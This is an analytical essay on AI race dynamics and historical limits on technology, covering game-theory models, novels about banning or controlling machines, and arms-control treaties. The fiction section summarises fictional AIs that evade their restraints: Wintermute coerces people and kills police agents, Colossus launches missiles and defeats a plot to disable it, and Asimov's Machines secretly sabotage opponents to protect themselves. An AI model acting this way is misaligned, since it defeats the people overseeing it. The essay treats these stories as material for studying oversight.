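Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a state must consider a catastrophe to be before it prefers a moratorium. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing none. For two equally capable states competing for a winner-takes-all prize, with fairly little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, their formulas give two thresholds. A state should pause alongside a pausing rival if it considers the catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. It should pause even while its rival races if the ratio is above 8.9. Between those values, it is a stable outcome for both states to pause or for both to race.

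Most people would presumably rate human extinction as more than nine times as bad as losing a technology race, so the model seems to strongly favour restraint. But a government that doesn't believe the 15 per cent figure has no reason to accept that conclusion. And when one state is ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025.

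### Why knowing more about a rival can raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitors that choose how much safety to give up, instead of only whether to race. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster.

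A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that team. At the highest enmity the model allows, it finds a rival's success exactly as bad as a disaster. Using that value and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
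| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams raise the danger because each has less to lose. A team slightly improves its chance of winning by cutting its precautions, but it also risks spoiling a victory it would have had anyway. That risk is serious with two ignorant teams, since each would have won half the time, but smaller with five, since each would have won only a fifth of the time.

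When all teams know everyone's capability, the danger rises because they can tell when the race is close. A leader that is far ahead can take full precautions, but one with a rival just behind it cuts nearly all of them. Teams without this information can't react to a narrow gap.

As an exception to the general rule, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. If enmity is half as strong and the maximum capability is 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

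These results depend on the assumption that cutting safety always makes a team faster. If careless work caused breakdowns and delays, teams in a close race would be less tempted to cut safety. The teams are also assumed to consider a disaster no worse than a hated rival's victory, which is odd if the disaster might kill them. Finally, the teams choose only once, so they can't make an agreement, check whether others are keeping it, and respond if someone breaks it. Verification is meant to make that checking possible.

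### Seeing a rival stop, or cheat

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other. Both profit from advancing their technology, but each advance risks a disaster that ends all profits, and a firm that stops cannot restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither advances past the point where it would stop if its rival were not advancing. A firm at that point is willing to stop because it knows its rival will see this and stop too. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may keep advancing forever, which in this model makes disaster certain.

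Faster news also has a drawback, because a firm that would soon learn if its rival stopped has less reason to stop first. When the firms only partly trust each other, somewhat better monitoring can therefore prevent an early stop that worse monitoring would have allowed, although very fast monitoring makes an early stop possible again.

Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models two firms that can slow down and speed up at will while safety research advances steadily. The firms run a risk only when the more advanced of them is ahead of safety research. Both race when the risk is low, but a high enough risk makes it rational for them to keep pace with safety research. At risks in between, either outcome is possible. In one example from this middle range, a leader facing a determined racer ends up only about 1.5 per cent worse off if it slows down temporarily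 than if it races, but that is enough to keep it racing. Pacing is easier when safety research is faster, because firms that wait for it give up less growth. Secrecy makes pacing harder, since the longer a firm can hide a new model, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

An agreement can also stop being worthwhile over time, even if everyone keeps it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines two countries that pause AI development while one is six months behind. The follower would at first need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas, and that help fades as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheated could advance. After two years, the follower could catch up in less than six months. The shorter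 the warning time, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and after about 19 months the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of the agreement.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. Gan's numbers are illustrative, not estimates, but they suggest that the five-year pause in one proposal he examines would need much cheaper monitoring or some other help. A limit on new chips would be an obvious candidate, since growth in computing power limits how long the agreement can last.

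### One mistake among five

Restraint can fail even if no competitor is trying to win. Suppose that five laboratories could each release a dangerous model, that releasing it would be a mistake, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 per cent. With 20 laboratories, it would be 88 per cent. The outcome depends on the most optimistic actor, who is quite likely to be the one who has made an error. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

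The calculation assumes that one laboratory's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. Laboratories that rely on the same faulty safety test would tend to be wrong together, and if they always were, the chance of a release would fall to 10 per cent. Any release would then involve all of them at once, which may be worse. Imitation could raise or lower the figure, because a laboratory might follow the first one to release or take the others' caution as a warning.

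Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that actors in this position defer to the group. If the five laboratories voted and released the model only with a majority, the chance of a mistaken release would drop to about 0.9 per cent. But the optimist would have to respect a vote he thinks is wrong, and the vote could also block a release that would be a good idea.

### Too early to know, too late to change

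Waiting until the danger is clear would reduce such disagreements, but by then restraint may be far harder. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, industries and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. The commission could not have foreseen what traffic would do to cities, and by the time those effects were clear, people depended on cars.

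He did not conclude that control is impossible. Since forecasts will often be wrong, he advised people to prefer decisions they can easily reverse and to avoid depending on a single technology. In AI, this favours selling access to a model over publishing its weights. Another response is to set a capability threshold, which applies before any harm occurs. A threshold works only if the developer measures the right thing, and the royal commission might well have measured the wrong one by setting a threshold for dust.

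### Is there a race at all?

In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that people who worried about AI were dismissing the idea of slowing it down without examining it. They pictured a worldwide ban, she wrote, and overlooked smaller steps such as persuading researchers to work on something else. They also assumed that AI development was an arms race. In an ordinary arms race the winner is safer than the loser, but winning doesn't make a developer safer if the machine is likely to destroy whoever builds it. Grace later compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person considers sprinting because he trusts himself to sprint more carefully than his neighbour.

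Countries sometimes race against rivals they only assume are competing. Zachary recalls the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which warned President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb was possible and pointed to German interest in uranium. The letter helped start the American project to build the bomb before Germany could, but Germany never made a sustained effort to build one.

That case also shows the weakness in Grace's argument. The United States built the bomb even though it had almost no competition. A mistaken belief in a race can produce everything people fear from a real one, and pointing out the mistake helps only if the other side listens. A competitor who thinks racing is safe will race, and may suspect that people who warn of the danger want to slow him down.

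Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a tougher objection, which is that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see how much they could gain by getting it first. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post that disputes his view, quotes him calling the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". Katzke and Futerman would answer that such a large prize makes the race itself more dangerous. Both points are true, but the first favors racing and the second favors restraint. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, A and c rise together, and theory alone can't determine which rises faster.

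The models can therefore show under what conditions competitors would hold back, but not how often those conditions occur. Changing one payoff from 4 to 2 turned the prisoner's dilemma into a game that trust could solve, and nobody can directly observe which payoff a government has in mind. The models help identify what to look for in a real case: whether the parties feared the technology more than they feared losing it to a rival, whether they could see each other cheat in time to respond, and how many others could have gone ahead alone. Finding out how often restraint followed requires historical evidence.

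## Limits on machines in fiction

Novelists have been imagining limits on machines since the 1860s. Their novels are no substitute for the historical evidence, but they often cover practical matters that a table of payoffs leaves out, such as who enforces a ban and what everyone else has to give up.

### Banning the machines

In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, wrote a letter about evolution to a Christchurch newspaper. *Darwin Among the Machines* treats machinery as a new kingdom of life, which people breed by keeping the useful varieties. People want convenience, so they keep making machines more self-regulating, without intending to build a master, until people are to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

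Butler recommends destroying every machine immediately. He adds that if people find this impossible, that proves they are already slaves. No reply can count against this argument, but it contains a sensible test of control, which is whether people could still get rid of the machine.

Butler wrote this letter before any other part of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), according to his *Preface to the Revised Edition*. The novel's narrator wanders into a country with roughly the technology of medieval Europe and a museum full of broken steam engines. Some 500 years earlier, a professor had convinced the Erewhonians that machines would replace them. He feared how fast machines were improving, rather than any existing machine. He wanted people to stop this progress "while we can still check it", and refused to rely on a machine's moral sense. An opponent argued a version of the compensation thesis,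 that machines are only extra limbs, but lost the debate.

The professor had called for destroying everything invented in the previous 300 years and said that less would be insufficient. The Erewhonians argued for years about the mangle, a laundry press that washerwomen liked, and settled on 271 years, which was just enough to ban it.

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, a ban on machinery caused a civil war that killed half the population. The opponents of machinery fought with the best weapons available and invented several more during the war. Afterwards they burned the engineers' books and workshops. Illness is a crime in Erewhon, and the law treats anyone who improves a machine as severely as someone with typhus. By the time the narrator arrives, offences are so rare that officials can be lenient about his watch. Scholars have worked out what the old machines did, but they have no intention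 of using them.

The ban on machinery lasts for centuries because hardly anyone wants to break it. In Butler's sequel, *Erewhon Revisited* (1901), the king wants to break it for the tax revenue that machinery would bring, and the queen wants a watch. The professors who defend the ban give way because their allies get authority over a new state religion in return, and an iron and steel works soon opens.

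For most of this time the Erewhonians have no competitor. But Butler ends the first novel with the narrator planning to return in an armed ship and carry them off to work on Australian sugar plantations, and a country without engines would have trouble stopping him.

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place thousands of years after a similar revolt. OpenFiction's glossary entry *The Butlerian Jihad* says that the crusade against thinking machines lasted 93 years, from 201 to 108 BG in the novel's calendar. It left a commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." People had built the machines to think for them. *On the Origins of Dune's Butlerian Jihad*, which traces the idea to Butler, notes that some humans then used the machines to enslave the rest.

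Unlike Butler's Erewhonians, Herbert's characters have replacements for the machines they banned. People called Mentats train from childhood to calculate and analyse, and the navigators of the Spacing Guild use a drug to foresee a safe path between the stars. The empire now depends on this drug instead of on computers, and because it comes from a single desert planet, anyone who can destroy the supply can hold the empire to ransom.

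In Herbert's Dune novels, people obey the ban on thinking machines mostly out of religious horror. Herbert shows no inspectors enforcing it across thousands of planets, and in the later novels engineers on the planet Ix profit from selling devices that come close to violating it. The Dune Wiki's *The Butlerian Jihad* explains the ban's durability more simply, as a way for Herbert to leave out computers and write about people and societies.

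### Giving the job to an institution

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), an international police force named after Alan Turing keeps AIs from becoming more intelligent than the law permits, and each AI is wired to a device that will destroy it if it tries to free itself.

In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, the Tessier-Ashpool family owns two AIs. One of the family's founders wanted the AIs to make the family company's decisions, and she seems to have given one of them, Wintermute, a compulsion to merge with the other. Wintermute can't remove its own restraints, so it recruits people to do it. It pays for an operation to repair a hacker's damaged nerves, and has the surgeons put sacs of poison in his arteries to make sure he finishes the work. When three agents from Turing, the agency that polices AIs, arrest him, Wintermute kills them with remote-controlled machinery. To release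 the last lock, a person has to speak a password that Wintermute is unable to know, and a member of the family does so.

The technical restraints in Gibson's novel work rather well. The police fail because they guard the AI more closely than they guard the people it can bribe, heal or threaten, and because the owner wanted the merger from the start.

In Keith Roberts's *Pavane* (1968), the Catholic Church decides which inventions people may use. The book is set four centuries after an assassin killed Elizabeth I in 1588 and Spain conquered England. Steam tractors haul freight along the roads, and signallers pass messages from tower to tower by semaphore. The Church allows petrol engines only up to 150 cubic centimetres, about the size of a scooter's.

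According to UnHerd, a key aim of the Church in Keith Roberts's novel *Pavane* was to hold back nuclear technology until humanity was ready for it. The limits last because the Church rules most of the competitors, so they do not race each other. The limits come with poverty, censorship and an Inquisition that tortures people. Rebellion eventually ends the Church's rule, and the closing chapter is set in a world with nuclear power. A character there argues that the Church knew it could not stop progress and meant only to slow it, and that the delay saved the world from something worse.

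The essay in UnHerd compares the Church to modern arms treaties and climate agreements, and argues that blocking one line of technology can help another, as limits on fossil fuels have helped renewable energy. But Roberts hints that his Church knows of an earlier civilisation that followed much the same history as ours and burned itself up. A real authority would have to impose the poverty and censorship without knowing whether the catastrophe was coming.

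### Keeping a person in charge

D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966) begins with the American president giving a computer control of the country's nuclear missiles because it reacts faster than people and does not panic. Its engineers seal it inside a mountain so that no enemy can tamper with it, but this also means they can't get in themselves.

Colossus soon discovers a similar Soviet machine and begins exchanging information with it. When the two governments cut the connection, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus's designer, Charles Forbin, then joins a plot to disable the warheads during routine maintenance, but Colossus finds out. Colossus has no off switch because a Soviet saboteur would have looked for one first. Securing a machine against outsiders partly conflicts with making it easy for its owners to stop.

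In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), an inventor horrified by a war that his discoveries made possible builds robots whose prime directive is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. He trusts people so little that he protects the robots' central computer against anyone who might try to change the directive. The robots follow it faithfully. They take over driving, cooking and carpentry because these can hurt people, and they operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. The inventor tries to destroy the central computer but fails, and the robots remove his memory of it.

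In Williamson's story, the safeguards work and the robots obey their directive, but the directive is bad. Norbert Wiener feared this problem in machines with a badly chosen purpose. The inventor had made the directive impossible to change, so no one could correct his mistake.

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four Machines plan the world economy, and their design forbids them to harm humanity. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, notices small failures, including surplus steel, a canal behind schedule and trouble at a mercury mine. He questions the officials who run each region, but the Machines' calculations are too complex for any of them to check. He suspects that members of a group opposed to the Machines are trying to discredit them by disobeying their instructions.

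The robot psychologist Susan Calvin thinks instead that the Machines expected the disobedience and allowed for it, and that they deliberately caused the failures so that their opponents would lose jobs and influence. In her view, they protect themselves because humanity needs them.

Byerley is on the loop, alert, powerful and suspicious, and he correctly notices that something is odd. He still can't tell whether the cause is a fault, sabotage or a deliberate policy, and he has only Calvin's theory to go on. The story is more useful than most because Calvin is delighted with the arrangement. Human oversight has failed even if the Machines are as benevolent as she believes.

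### Machines that people can't live without

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground cells, where the Machine supplies air, food and music and lets them talk by screen. Their ancestors built it for comfort. People still formally run it through committees, but each understands only a small part of it.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), the Machine that keeps people alive underground breaks down gradually. Odd noises spoil the music, the artificial fruit goes mouldy, and the bath water starts to smell. People complain at first, then get used to it. Eventually the apparatus that repairs the Machine needs repair, and nobody knows how to fix it. When the Machine stops, the people underground die, although a few outcasts survive on the surface.

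In 1863 Samuel Butler wanted to destroy every machine, but the professor in his 1872 novel *Erewhon* concedes that people who lost all their machines, and the knowledge to make more, would die out within six weeks, so he spares the older ones. He also warns that suddenly giving up steam power would be like doubling the population without any more food, and that dependence on machines grows so gradually that people will hardly notice it. David Collingridge made a similar argument about timing a century later. An off switch is of little use to people who would die without the machines it stops, so anyone relying on one needs to know how long people could manage after using it.

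### Fiction as evidence

Most of these limits fail, but their failure is very weak evidence about limits in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, objects to people who answer an argument about AI by mentioning *The Terminator*. He named the mistake in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, and developed the point in the essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). A summary posted by MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence* describes fiction as unrepresentative data, because writers invent and select events to make a story.

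Published fiction strongly favors stories in which people lose control of machines, because a novel in which the engineers successfully switch off the computer in the first few pages would struggle to find a publisher. Vivid detail also misleads readers, since it makes a story more convincing but less likely to happen exactly as told.

A defender of fiction can reply that an improbable story can still be useful. A proposed ban is a plan with several steps, and a novelist who has to get characters through those steps may discover that one is missing. An engineer can learn from *Colossus* to ask who can get into the mountain that houses the computer, even if the rest of the plot is unlikely.

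*Erewhon* is a good test of both positions. The repeal of its ban depends on a new religion, a king who wants money and a queen who wants a watch. If these were independent and each had an even chance, all three would coincide one time in eight. That number is useless as a forecast, because Butler picked the events and a ban could collapse in many other ways. The ban's survival for 500 years in the novel is also no evidence of how long a real ban would last, so Yudkowsky's objection holds completely here.

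The Erewhonians in Butler's novel picked a date and set out to destroy everything invented since. They needed advanced weapons to defeat people who had advanced weapons, a problem that would arise in any country where some people refuse to disarm. The Erewhonians also chose which machines to destroy by age, which is a poor measure of danger, as the mangle shows. Caps on training compute rely on a similarly imperfect measure.

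The reply therefore holds, but only for the parts of a story that a reader can check without trusting the author. A reader can work out that enforcers need weapons, but not, from *Erewhon*, whether kings usually prefer revenue to safety. Writers can also hide a missing step as easily as expose one, as Herbert does when he relies on a commandment where inspectors would be needed.

### WarGames and the directive of 1984

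Fiction can also change policy without being good evidence. The best-known example involving computers is the film *WarGames* (1983). In it, a drill reveals that many missile officers would refuse to launch, so the American military replaces them with a computer. A teenager breaks into the computer, thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a nuclear war.

President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to TWZ's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. Four days later he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked whether it could really happen, according to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*. General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, promised to find out, and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president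 thought.

Reagan's government then issued NSDD-145. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) calls it the first White House policy directive on hacking. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* ranks the episode among the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington.

The sequence of events is fairly well established, but most accounts of it trace back to one journalist, Fred Kaplan, and his book *Dark Territory*. Kaplan is imprecise about the timing. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he said the directive came ten months after Vessey's answer, but the date given by Smarter MSP, 17 September 1984, makes the gap about fifteen months.

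It is harder to say what would have happened without the film, because specialists already knew about the danger. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned about it in 1967, and the screenwriters consulted him. Kaplan (2016) also reports that the directive's main author, Donald Latham, was a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying service. The directive put the NSA in charge of securing all the nation's computers, including private ones. Congress objected and passed a law overriding it. The film probably explains why the president asked about computer security in June 1983, but the directive's main author brought his own background and ideas to it.

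The directive also addressed only one of the two dangers in *WarGames*. Its full title, according to the Modern War Institute, was "National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security", and it dealt with keeping intruders out. The teenager in the film could bring the world close to war only because officials had already removed the people who might have refused to launch.

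## Weapons that states limited by agreement

Governments have often agreed to limit weapons that they knew how to build, so arms treaties are the best-documented evidence on whether rivals can restrain themselves. A treaty counts as restraint only if somebody wanted the weapon and could build it, a decision stopped it rather than cost or failure, and the limit lasted without the competition moving elsewhere.

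### A ceiling on battleships

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning battleships larger than any that had fought in the First World War, and all three were struggling to pay for them. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington that November by proposing that they scrap 66 ships, 30 of them American. The Washington Naval Treaty, signed in February 1922, capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers) and of its aircraft carriers.

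| Navy | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of capital ships for five governments in the ratio 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches, and the governments agreed to build almost none for ten years. Navies could otherwise have disputed how to measure a ship's weight, so the treaty defined it as the weight of the ship ready for war, with crew, ammunition and stores aboard but no fuel.

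Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60. American codebreakers had read a telegram from the Japanese government allowing its delegates to accept 60 if they had to, so Hughes waited for them to do so. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on several of their Pacific islands.

The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it began a new capital ship or carrier and how large the ship would be. Beyond that, governments relied on naval attachés, newspapers and spies. This worked well enough for battleships, which take years to build in shipyards that thousands of people can see. But it was much harder for foreigners to judge a ship's weight than to count ships. Italy's cruiser *Gorizia* was well over 1,000 tons heavier than the rules allowed, and the British found out only in 1936, when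 an explosion forced her into dock at Gibraltar.

Competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited less strictly. It capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not cap the number a navy could have. All five navies were soon building cruisers up to these limits. A conference in Geneva failed to stop this in 1927. Another in London in 1930 limited heavy cruisers, defined as those with guns larger than 6.1 inches, to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Japan then built four large cruisers with 6.1-inch guns, and replaced those guns with 8-inch ones after the limits lapsed.

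The move to aircraft carriers mattered more. The treaty let the United States and Japan each convert two unfinished capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them. Two of the six Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, had begun as a battlecruiser and a battleship. The five governments had restricted capital ships, which admirals valued most in 1922, more tightly than the carriers that replaced them.

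Many Japanese officers had always resented the lower ratio. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired two years later. In 1937 Japanese workers began building the battleship *Yamato* behind screens of rope matting. The ship weighed nearly twice the old limit and carried 18-inch guns.

The battleship limits clearly restrained something that people wanted, since the United States sank one new battleship as a target when it was about three-quarters finished. It is harder to tell how much of the restraint was due to cost, because Congress might well have refused to pay for the whole American programme anyway. But a government that cut its navy alone would have fallen behind, and the treaty let all the signatories save money at once. The limits held for about 14 years, a respectable result for rivals who could not inspect each other.

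### Who has nuclear weapons

States have used separate agreements to limit who has nuclear weapons and how anyone may test them. No treaty limits the explosive power of deployed weapons, although bombs did stop getting more powerful.

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, five states that had already exploded a bomb could keep their weapons, while every other member promised not to acquire any. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

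Kennedy's figure was a warning about what would happen without agreements, so the gap between 20 and nine doesn't measure what the treaty achieved. In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas writes that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, for various reasons. West Germany had American protection and less need for its own bomb, while South Korea and Taiwan gave up their efforts under American pressure. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs before joining the treaty in 1991. States that had already decided against the bomb were also the most likely to sign, which makes the treaty look more effective than it was.

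The treaty probably still helped, because a state that forgoes nuclear weapons wants to know that its neighbours are doing the same. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. For the first two decades they mainly inspected sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a large secret programme, some of it at a complex they had regularly visited. The agency responded with a stricter agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, but members can choose whether to accept it.

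The treaty did not cap the arsenals of the five nuclear states. The world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000. It has since fallen to roughly 12,000, mostly because the United States and Russia retired weapons after the Cold War.

### Testing and the largest bombs

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space. Fallout from the tests had been turning up in milk and in children's teeth. Underground tests remained legal, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty succeeded as a public health measure but did little to stop them from developing weapons.

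A complete ban on nuclear tests followed in 1996. It is still not in force because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so. Most of these holdouts have nevertheless acted as if it were in force. From 1999 to 2025 only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon, and monitoring stations around the world detected all six explosions. The older nuclear powers can do without tests partly because they have so much data from past tests to use in computer simulations. A test ban also does little to stop a state from making a simple first bomb. The United States, for example, dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design.

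The largest bomb ever exploded was a Soviet one, tested in October 1961. It had a yield of about 50 megatons, equal to 50 million tons of TNT, and its designers had halved its full power to reduce the fallout. In 1954, the Hungarian-American physicist Edward Teller had proposed to government advisers a weapon of 10,000 megatons, some 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein found in the minutes that one adviser was shocked and said the device would contaminate the earth, while the physicist Isidor Rabi thought the talk about it was an advertising stunt.

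Nobody built the bomb, and it appears in Maas's list of technologies that people chose not to pursue. Moral horror may have played a part, but very large bombs are also an inefficient way to destroy things. The blast radius grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area destroyed grows with the yield to the power of two thirds. A 50-megaton bomb therefore flattens about 14 times the area that a one-megaton bomb does, while fifty one-megaton bombs, spread out, flatten 50 times the area. The 50-megaton Soviet bomb also weighed about 27 tonnes, and the bomber that carried it had to fly without its bomb-bay doors.

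More accurate missiles further reduced the need for large warheads. If a missile lands half as far from a hardened target, it can destroy the target with an eighth of the yield. Both superpowers concentrated on improving accuracy and fitting several smaller warheads on one missile.

The 1963 treaty made it impractical to test very large bombs, since nobody could contain such an explosion underground. But the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Senate that year that the United States could develop a bomb of 50 to 60 megatons without any more tests, and it never did. The main reason seems to be that such bombs lacked a military use, which is almost certainly enough to explain why Teller's design was never built.

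Maas's warning still applies to other abandoned weapons, some of which might have worked. The best way to tell whether a state gave up a weapon out of restraint or because it had little use is to find out what the decision-makers said to one another at the time.

### Two bans, one with inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers doubted that germs added much to the power of a country with nuclear weapons, and feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. It has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

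The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty but secretly expanded its own programme at about the time it signed. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, many at supposedly civilian institutes. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts suspected the real cause, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect the site. The military's responsibility was not admitted until 1992, by President Yeltsin. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

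The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has its own inspectorate in The Hague. Members declare their stocks, and inspectors watch them being destroyed and visit ordinary chemical factories. By July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its stocks, members had eliminated more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons.

The Soviet case shows that a state can hide an enormous violation for well over a decade when a ban has no inspections. But inspections have not prevented violations of the chemical treaty. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet the inspectorate's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. In September 2017 the inspectorate confirmed that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. Six months later somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in England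 with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

Inspectors are good at confirming that a declared stock is gone but much worse at finding an undeclared one. The treaty lets members demand an inspection of any suspicious site at short notice, but none of them did so in its first 25 years.

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons also differ in ways unrelated to inspections. Armies need chemical weapons by the tonne, whereas a laboratory can grow a dangerous germ from a few cells, using the same equipment that makes vaccines. The Soviet Union violated the biological treaty during the Cold War and dissolved before the chemical one opened for signature. With two cases and so many differences, nobody can tell how much of the chemical treaty's better record comes from its inspections.

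Visits to laboratories in the 1990s provide slightly better evidence. In 1991, British and American experts toured four Soviet institutes. They knew where to go only because a Soviet scientist had defected and described the programme. Their hosts had cleaned up and stopped them from seeing everything, but the experts left more suspicious than when they arrived.

Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet biological weapons programme, had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. On the return visit in December 1991, he toured American sites and found no sign of a weapons programme. He defected the next year. If other Soviet officials shared his assumption, earlier inspections might have removed one of their reasons to cheat, as inspectors' reports do in the worked game where trust decides the outcome. This is only one man's account, though, and the Soviet programme had other supporters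 who valued the weapons for their own sake.

### The guns that Japan did not give up

The best-known account of a country giving up a weapon is probably wrong. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, described how Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543. Within a few decades, Japanese craftsmen were making them in huge numbers and armies were winning battles with them. According to Perrin, the Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in 1603, then brought gunmaking under central control and let orders dwindle, and warriors who found guns dishonourable returned to the sword. Perrin, who had nuclear weapons in mind, took this as proof that people can choose to abandon a technology.

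Historians of Japan accept that the guns arrived but dispute almost everything else in this account. The shoguns licensed and restricted firearms but did not abolish them. Their armouries and those of the regional lords stayed full, and samurai continued to study gunnery. Both sides used guns in the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38. The historian David Howell showed in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that guns were common in the countryside, where farmers used them to keep wild animals off their crops.

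Peace also explains the decline that did occur more simply than honour does. After Shimabara, Japan fought no major war for more than two centuries, and an army that isn't fighting has little reason to order better guns. When American warships posed a real threat in 1853, Japanese authorities soon began to buy and copy modern weapons.

Japan's 250-year ban on firearms, which Maas lists among his cases of restraint, therefore never existed. But Japanese guns hardly improved for two hundred years under a government that controlled their manufacture and had no serious rival. Perrin's version has survived mostly because it makes a good story and few of the people who repeat it read Japanese. Some of the other cases on long lists of restraint will probably also turn out to be weaker than claimed when specialists examine them.

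### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. A drone is not an autonomous weapon if its pilot decides when to fire, and a weapon can be autonomous without containing any AI.

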